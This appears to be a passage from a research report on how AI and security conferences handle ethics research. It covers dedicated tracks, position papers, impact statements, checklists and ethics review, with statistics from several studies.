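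The language-processing conferences are closer to the ethics conferences than to the machine learning ones. Safety research can't explain the low figure in the bottom row. Even if all the safety papers at general conferences had appeared at these four conferences, race-focused papers would still be only about 2.5% of their ethics papers.

One likely reason is the kind of evidence that research on race tends to use. Of the 77 papers that name Black or African-diaspora communities, 21% draw on research participants, 19% on systems in use and 14% on audits, compared with 10%, 5% and 5% of ethics papers in general. Machine learning conferences mostly publish new methods tested on standard datasets, and an interview study doesn't fit that form. Language researchers can often find the harm in the text itself, for example when a filter wrongly marks African American English as toxic, so they can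 study race with their usual tools.

Silva and Oduro's count of race-focused papers leaves out another 196 that mention race only as an attribute in a dataset. These may include a general method for equalising error rates between groups, which could do more against racial discrimination than a paper that discusses race at length. So the main tracks do address discrimination, but mostly through work that treats it as a mathematical property of any two groups.

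Ethics conferences have attracted research on race without attracting many more Black authors. Acuna and Liang estimated that 3.4% of authors at FAccT and AIES were Black, compared with 2.7% at the computer science conferences, a difference that was not statistically significant. They used a model to guess authors' race from their names, which is unreliable. *Blooming in Muddy Waters*, Tafesse's year-long study for the research institute Data & Society, also found that scholars of colour were underrepresented at three AI ethics conferences, although they had set much of the field's agenda.

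Success is the better description for privacy and for fairness as a mathematical problem, because both appear at the ethics conferences and in the main tracks. Research on race, and probably work on governance and participation, appears mainly at the ethics conferences, as the exit reading predicts. But calling this an exit assumes that the research was once in the machine learning main tracks, or would have been accepted there, and there is little sign of either. In 2020, the first year of the count, Silva and Oduro found only 17 race-focused ethics papers across all ten conferences. By 2025 there were 69, but most of the growth may be work that would never have been submitted to machine learning conferences.

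## Dedicated tracks, impact statements and ethics review

Since 2018, general conferences have tried to bring ethics into their main programmes by opening tracks with criteria other than technical novelty or by requiring every paper to discuss its possible consequences. A track can add research on ethics to the proceedings, while a requirement mostly adds a few sentences to papers on other subjects. Prates and colleagues had already criticised the scarcity of research on ethics in the main tracks, and they also wanted AI researchers in general to think about the effects of their own work.

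### AAAI's special tracks

AAAI came closest to the 2018 proposal. Its special track on AI for social impact first ran at the 2019 conference, a few months after Prates and colleagues published their paper, so it is unlikely to have been a response to them. AAAI later added a track on alignment.

Neither track is quite what Prates and colleagues had in mind. A paper on planning community health workers' visits could do well in the social impact track because it applies AI to a social problem, even if it raises no moral question about AI itself. The alignment track covers what most definitions class as safety research. A paper on whether employers may monitor their staff with face recognition might not fit either track.

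Researchers could also submit ethics papers to AAAI's ordinary technical tracks, since the conference's scope includes ethics. The AAAI 2024 proceedings fill 21 issues, so anyone counting ethics papers has to decide which tracks to include. If Stanford HAI's team included different tracks in 2024 and 2025, that might explain the sudden fall in AAAI's share of responsible AI papers.

### Position papers at ICML and NeurIPS

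ICML and NeurIPS have instead opened tracks for papers that argue for a view. In *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers*, Wagstaff (2023) announced that reviewers would judge these papers mainly on whether they offered a compelling perspective that deserved more exposure in the field. NeurIPS followed in 2025. In *NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*, Engelhardt and Rudin (2025) pointed out that people now encounter the community's methods in high-stakes settings, and invited papers on how those methods might serve good or destructive ends in government, the military, medicine and law.

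Criteria like these suit ethics research much better than the main track's do, since a legal or moral argument doesn't need a new algorithm. Six of the eight topics that ICML suggested for 2026 are at least partly about law or ethics, including copyright, privacy, regulation and responsible use. Reviewers consider whether a paper supports its position, answers credible opponents and explains who should do what next, but they don't have to agree with it.

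ICML, though, requires a position to be "falsifiable" to count as a proper scientific contribution, which is awkward for moral arguments. Evidence could show that banning some kind of model would not reduce harm, but it could not show that people have no right to an explanation of decisions about them. A strict reviewer could reject a paper on that right for this reason alone. The NeurIPS 2026 call has no such condition and allows arguments from reasoning, and methods from any discipline, as long as claims about machine learning systems rest on suitable technical research.

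The accepted position papers cover both ethics and other subjects. Among the ICML 2025 oral papers listed in dblp's *42nd ICML 2025* (2025), one argues that safety research should prioritise the future of work, another that regulators of generative AI can learn from the regulation of social media, and a third that competitions are the best way to evaluate models. ICML's *2026 position papers* (2026) include one that criticises forecasts of exponential growth in AI capabilities, which has little to do with ethics. A full count would be easy at ICML, because every position paper's title has to begin with "Position:".

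Indirect signs suggest that social questions made up a large part of the NeurIPS track in its first year. Many people thought the track was biased against technical topics, the reverse of the 2018 complaint. NeurIPS (2026) replied that some of the technical papers belonged in the main track, but conceded that the reviewers' expertise may have been one-sided. This year's chairs chose FAccT papers to compare with their submissions, and NeurIPS (2026) describes these papers as "similar in style and content to many NeurIPS position papers".

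### How few position papers NeurIPS accepted

*Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track* (Engelhardt and Gorman, 2025) reports that the track began with 657 submissions. The chairs rejected 140 (21%) before review, some because the argument was hard to follow and others because they were "semi-technical" papers, whose main point was that everyone should adopt the authors' own method. NeurIPS (2025) accepted 40 of the 496 papers that remained after withdrawals, or about 8%, a third of the main track's rate.

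The chairs deliberately accepted few papers so that each would get more publicity. They say they had "a wealth of great papers", and at the main track's acceptance rate they would have accepted about 122. They also left out some good papers that required specialised knowledge, since these might not interest a wide audience. This criterion could count against a careful analysis of a particular law. The chairs recommend that future tracks aim for a higher acceptance rate.

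NeurIPS is so large that 40 position papers can barely change its share of ethics papers. The main track had an estimated 222 ethics papers that year, so even if all 40 position papers were about ethics, the share would rise only from 4.2% to 4.9%.

Submissions rose 47% to 969 in 2026, but much of the increase may be AI-written text. The chairs ran the submissions through a commercial detector, which splits a paper into passages of a few hundred words and estimates whether AI wrote each one. It flagged every passage in 28.2% of the 2026 submissions, compared with 8.2% of the 2025 papers that the chairs tested. Submissions grew by roughly 15% if such papers are excluded. The detector seems fairly reliable, since it didn't flag half or more of the passages in any of 159 FAccT papers from 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

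The track allows AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. After rerunning the detector on shorter passages and checking what authors had declared, the chairs rejected 178 submissions and asked for evidence of human authorship for another 123. An increase in submissions is therefore weak evidence that more researchers want to write about social questions.

### Whether a position track is a side room

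A position track is part of the main conference but not of the main track. According to NeurIPS, the poster sessions of its 2025 main conference consisted of papers from the main track, the datasets and benchmarks track and the position track. Accepted position papers also enter the proceedings. The 2018 study objected that workshops are separate from the main programme, but this objection doesn't apply to position papers.

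In its first year, the NeurIPS track still had some of the weaknesses of a side venue. It had its own reviewers and timetable, and it fell behind schedule. About 35% of the reviewers didn't respond, and decisions came so late that some authors missed the deadline for submitting a rejected paper elsewhere. Authors also had to fill in a survey instead of replying to their reviewers directly, because the chairs worried that authors might bully reviewers.

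NeurIPS changed most of this for 2026. The position track now draws reviewers from the same pool as the other tracks, follows their timetable and lets authors discuss the reviews. If reviewers are late in reviewing a position paper, NeurIPS may withhold the reviews of their own papers, including those in the main track. This rule is a sign of commitment, because the conference enforces reviewing for a small track with a penalty that matters to people in the largest one.

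NeurIPS may reject a position paper that clearly meets the criteria of another track, and authors have to explain in up to 250 words why their paper belongs in the position track. Technical research on fairness or privacy therefore stays in the main track, while a moral argument without a new result goes to the position track. Critics could object that this keeps moral arguments out of the main track, but the main tracks publish so few philosophical papers anyway that the division probably makes little difference. It also gives such papers a place where reviewers can't reject them just for lacking an experiment.

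Separating the position track from the main track creates a risk for papers that fall between the two. Suppose a team measures how often a hiring model rejects older applicants and then argues that employers should stop using it. Main-track reviewers may find the measurement too simple, and position-track reviewers may call it an ordinary empirical paper. Authors can't switch tracks after submitting, so if they choose the wrong one, they have to try another conference.

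### From the 2020 statement to today's checklist

The broader impact statement that NeurIPS introduced in 2020 had to cover ethical aspects and future consequences for society. Most authors had never written one, and there was no established model to follow.

Nanayakkara and colleagues (2021) read a sample of 300 impact statements and found many of them vague. They recorded whether authors described consequences as good or bad, how specific and how certain the descriptions were, which areas they mentioned, such as bias, labour, privacy and the environment, and what authors suggested doing about possible harm.

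In *AI Ethics Statements* (2022), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all of that year's papers and compared them by country, subject and type of employer. They concluded that authors needed better incentives, clearer guidance and more openness about the process. On this view, the statements were poor partly because NeurIPS didn't explain what a good one would contain or reward authors for writing one.

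NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist in 2021. The version in *FormCoach* (2025), a paper on an AI exercise coach, shows how it works:

1. Authors attach the checklist after the references, where it doesn't count towards the page limit. NeurIPS rejects papers without one before review.
2. They answer each question with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and add a justification of one or two sentences.
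3. Reviewers, area chairs, senior area chairs and ethics reviewers can all see the answers, and reviewers take them into account as one factor in their evaluation.
4. Authors revise the checklist if necessary, and NeurIPS publishes it with the final paper.

One question is whether the research conforms to the NeurIPS code of ethics. Another is whether the paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society.

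Answers to the question on effects are easy to misread. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) answered "yes" because it included an impact statement, then explained that the work was mostly theoretical and raised no concerns. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) answered "no", although it briefly described one benefit, that its statistical method could reduce p-hacking (trying analyses until one gives a significant result). It acknowledged leaving out negative effects.

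The paper that answered "no" may well say more about society than the one that answered "yes". Two papers can't show how common such answers are, but they show that the proportion of "yes" answers would be a bad measure of how much authors think about ethics. The diffusion paper also states that the research conforms to the NeurIPS "code of conduct". The question is about the code of ethics, which is a different document, and the mistake suggests that the authors answered in a hurry.

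ICML still requires an impact statement in main-track papers. The ACL conferences instead require a section on the limitations of the research, which doesn't have to mention society. Authors also complete a checklist on responsible research and can add a separate ethics statement. It is easier to require a limitations section in every paper, since all research has limitations but a proof about grammars may cause no foreseeable harm.

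Both ICML and NeurIPS exempt position papers from these rules in 2026. ICML's reason is that a position paper should itself explain its impact.

### Who reviews a paper for ethics

Every paper is covered by a checklist, but ethics review is only for the few that may have done harm or might do so after publication. A NeurIPS reviewer who notices a possible problem can flag the paper, and an ethics reviewer then reads it and advises the people who decide on acceptance. NeurIPS sought volunteer ethics reviewers again in 2026, according to a notice listed by the news aggregator Feedbagel. At ICML in 2025, position papers came under the same ethics review policy as the rest of the conference, according to ICML.

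In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Dralle and colleagues (2026) studied ethics review at computer security conferences. They interviewed ten senior and ten junior researchers and analysed 99 calls for papers from the four leading conferences. Three of the four have a research ethics committee. One or two committee members read each flagged paper, question the authors and make a recommendation, but only the programme chairs can reject a paper. In a few cases, chairs have published a controversial paper with a statement about its ethics on the first page.

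The weakest point of ethics review is its reliance on reviewers to flag papers. Reviewers who concentrate on technical details may not notice an ethical problem, and then the committee never sees the paper. One interviewee suggested that committees also check a random sample of unflagged papers, which would show how much reviewers miss.

Review also comes too late to prevent harm from the research itself. In the best-known case in security, researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted deliberately faulty code to the Linux operating system, without asking its maintainers, to see whether they would notice. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper for 2021, and a public controversy followed. The researchers had already run the experiment by the time the paper was reviewed, so a rejection could only have denied them a publication. Three junior interviewees wanted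 to consult a committee while planning a study. Two senior interviewees recalled such a service, which closed partly because hardly anyone used it.

### What changed at security conferences

Security conferences are a useful comparison because they introduced their ethics rules gradually, and Hantke and colleagues counted how many papers mentioned ethics during that time. They searched the full text of papers from 2000 to 2024 for terms typical of ethics sections, such as "review board" and "ethical concerns". These terms were almost absent until the late 2000s but appeared in 22.3% of papers by 2024.

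| Conference | Ethics first in the call for papers | Ethics committee by early 2026 | Ethics section required of all papers | Papers with ethics terms in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | 2013 | Yes | Since 2025 | 28.3% |
| NDSS | 2015 | Yes | No | 20.7% |
| IEEE S&P | 2017 | Yes | No | 23.0% |
| CCS | 2017 | No | No | 16.5% |

USENIX Security, the first to mention ethics in its call, has the highest share, and CCS, the only one without a committee, has the lowest. One would expect this if the rules worked, but four conferences are very few, and they may attract different kinds of research. Studies with human participants usually mention ethics because universities require approval for them, so the overall increase may partly reflect the growth of such studies. Hantke and colleagues warn about this and treat the count as background to the interviews.

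The count stops just before USENIX Security made ethics sections compulsory, so it can't measure the rule's effect. But it shows that many authors were already writing about ethics when no top conference required everyone to. In 2024, 72% of USENIX Security papers had none of the ethics terms, and a year later every submission needed an ethics section. The conference rejected more than 20% of submissions in the first cycle, mostly because they lacked the section.

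These rules deal mainly with how researchers do their work, such as whether they asked people for consent and warned companies about a flaw before publishing it. The NeurIPS question on broader impacts is usually harder to answer because it concerns what other people may later do with the results. A security researcher knows whether she warned the company, but someone who proves a theorem about image generators can only guess how they will be used.

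Seven interviewees described a shift from informal discussions of ethics, at first in small venues such as workshops, to formal procedures. One called the workshops around 2010 the starting point for the Menlo Report, a set of ethical principles for research on information technology published in 2012. None of the four conferences mentioned that report in a call for papers until 2022. The discussion took ten years to reach the main conferences, and interviewees gave much of the credit to the Linux scandal.

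### Which complaint each measure answers

A conference could have excellent impact statements and no research on ethics. A search of titles would miss the statements, while a search of the full text would find ethics mentioned in every paper, even if each statement only said there was nothing to discuss. Anyone counting ethics papers after 2020 therefore has to distinguish papers that study ethics from those that mention it only in a required statement.

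| Measure | Effect on research about ethics | Effect on papers about other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI's special tracks | More papers on social uses of AI and on alignment | None directly |
| Position tracks | More arguments on social questions, though few papers at NeurIPS | None directly |
| Impact statements and checklists | None directly | Every author has to answer, often briefly |
| Ethics review | None directly | Close attention to a few papers |

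Only the dedicated tracks address the complaint that the leading conferences published little on ethics. Impact statements and checklists are meant to get researchers to consider the consequences of their own work.

The share of ethics papers at the general conferences changed little between 2021 and 2025, while NeurIPS authors were filling in checklists. If having to think about misuse every year eventually leads some researchers to study it, the effect must have been small.

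### Routine text

The usual objection to statements and checklists is that authors soon learn which sentences satisfy the rule and repeat them. The interviews support this. Two junior researchers mentioned copying ethics sections from other papers or using a language model to write them. A programme chair said of the USENIX Security rule that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it", mainly because of the rejections. Another senior researcher compared it to strict password rules, which led people to reuse weak passwords.

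AI makes the objection more serious. In 2020 even a dull impact statement took its author a few minutes of thought, but a language model can now write a fluent one in seconds. Authors already use such tools for other parts of their papers. The position-track chairs sampled 2026 submissions to the NeurIPS track on evaluations and datasets, and the detector flagged at least half of the text in 43.7% of them. A well-written statement is therefore very weak evidence that anyone thought about the consequences.

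Defenders of a universal rule can reply that it is meant for a minority of papers. One interviewee said the worst ethical problems are in papers whose authors "don't realize that ethics is applicable". These authors would never volunteer a statement, and a rule that applied only to sensitive research would miss them, because they don't think their research is sensitive. For everyone else, a short statement that nothing is at stake may be correct.

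On this argument, routine text in most papers is acceptable if the rule changes enough of the others. If authors spend ten minutes per submission on the ethics questions, and one submission in 200 becomes safer or more careful as a result, each improvement takes about 33 hours of authors' time, which seems worthwhile. If the rate is one in 10,000, each improvement takes nearly 1,700 hours, and the conference would do better to pay for more ethics reviewers. The ten minutes and both rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

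More than half of the researchers interviewed said that writing ethics sections helped them reflect on their work, and one said they had thought more about ethics for USENIX Security in 2025 than for any other conference. These answers are somewhat encouraging, but people who care about ethics are more likely to agree to an interview about it, and researchers can report that a rule made them think without having changed their experiments.

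Several interviewees suggested a checklist like the one at NeurIPS to make ethics sections clearer and prevent rejections over formalities. NeurIPS had moved from free text to a checklist four years before USENIX Security made free text compulsory. A checklist is quicker to fill in and harder to forget, but it also makes it easier to avoid thinking. Hantke and colleagues recommend a compromise in which every author works through four short questions (who is affected, how, what could reduce the harm, and whether to go ahead). Only those whose answers reveal a possible problem would have to write a full section.

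A good test of these rules would look at the research instead of the statements. USENIX Security made ethics sections compulsory in 2025 and CCS did not, so a test could compare their papers from before and after that year. If the rule works, the proportion of studies that asked participants for consent, or warned companies about security flaws before publication, should have risen more at USENIX Security. The difference would probably understate the effect, because many of the same people submit to both conferences and would bring any new habits to CCS.
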